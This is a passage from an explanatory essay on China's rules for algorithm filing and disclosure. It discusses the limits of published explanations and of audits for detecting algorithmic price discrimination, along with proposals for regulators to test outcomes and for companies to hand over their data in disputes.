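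Liu Tianlong, then a master's student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, criticised the filing system in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025). He found its legal status disputed, the required contents unclear and the arrangements for public disclosure inadequate. The status matters because Chinese law doesn't let government departments create licences through their own regulations, so filing needs a stronger legal basis if it works as a licence. Liu would treat filing as a factual act, which records information without granting or removing a right. He also wants clearer limits on what companies must submit and better rules on what the public can see.

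### How much disclosure helps

In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish the basic rationale, aims and operation of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Article 16 of the 2022 provisions already required much the same.

General explanations of algorithms are of limited use in a particular dispute. Liu Xinyu told Xinmin Weekly about a law student whose dance videos usually drew a few hundred views. One suddenly drew dozens of times as many, along with obscene comments. She suspected that the platform had tagged it as sexually suggestive and recommended it to people who wanted such material. Liu and his colleagues thought it would be hard to obtain the platform's reasoning, algorithms or tags as evidence. A published statement that the platform recommends videos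 according to users' interests would not have helped her, because she needed the platform's record for that video.

Even full access to an algorithm may not reveal whether it discriminates on price. According to the 2022 essay that CSIS translated, an auditor can read the weight that a linear regression, one of the simplest prediction methods, gives to each piece of information about a user. If such a model set prices, a positive weight on past purchases would show that loyal customers paid more, other things being equal. Deep learning passes the same information through many layers of calculation, and the intermediate values often have no ordinary meaning. Companies also derive new labels from old data, such as "considerable buying power" from a phone model and a shopping list, so deleting purchase history from a pricing model might not remove its influence.

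The essay questioned whether regulators could easily verify companies' own audits, because an algorithm's effects show up only in statistics covering many users over a long time. This is a better argument for testing results than for giving up on oversight. Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin University, proposed in 法治日报 that regulators use data analysis to detect price discrimination automatically. The China Consumers Association's 2021 proposals would also have required companies in a dispute to give their algorithms and underlying data to regulators, courts or outside experts. In the Sanya case, such disclosure could have shown whether the 211 yuan came from a new-customer discount and whether the gold member's history had affected her price.
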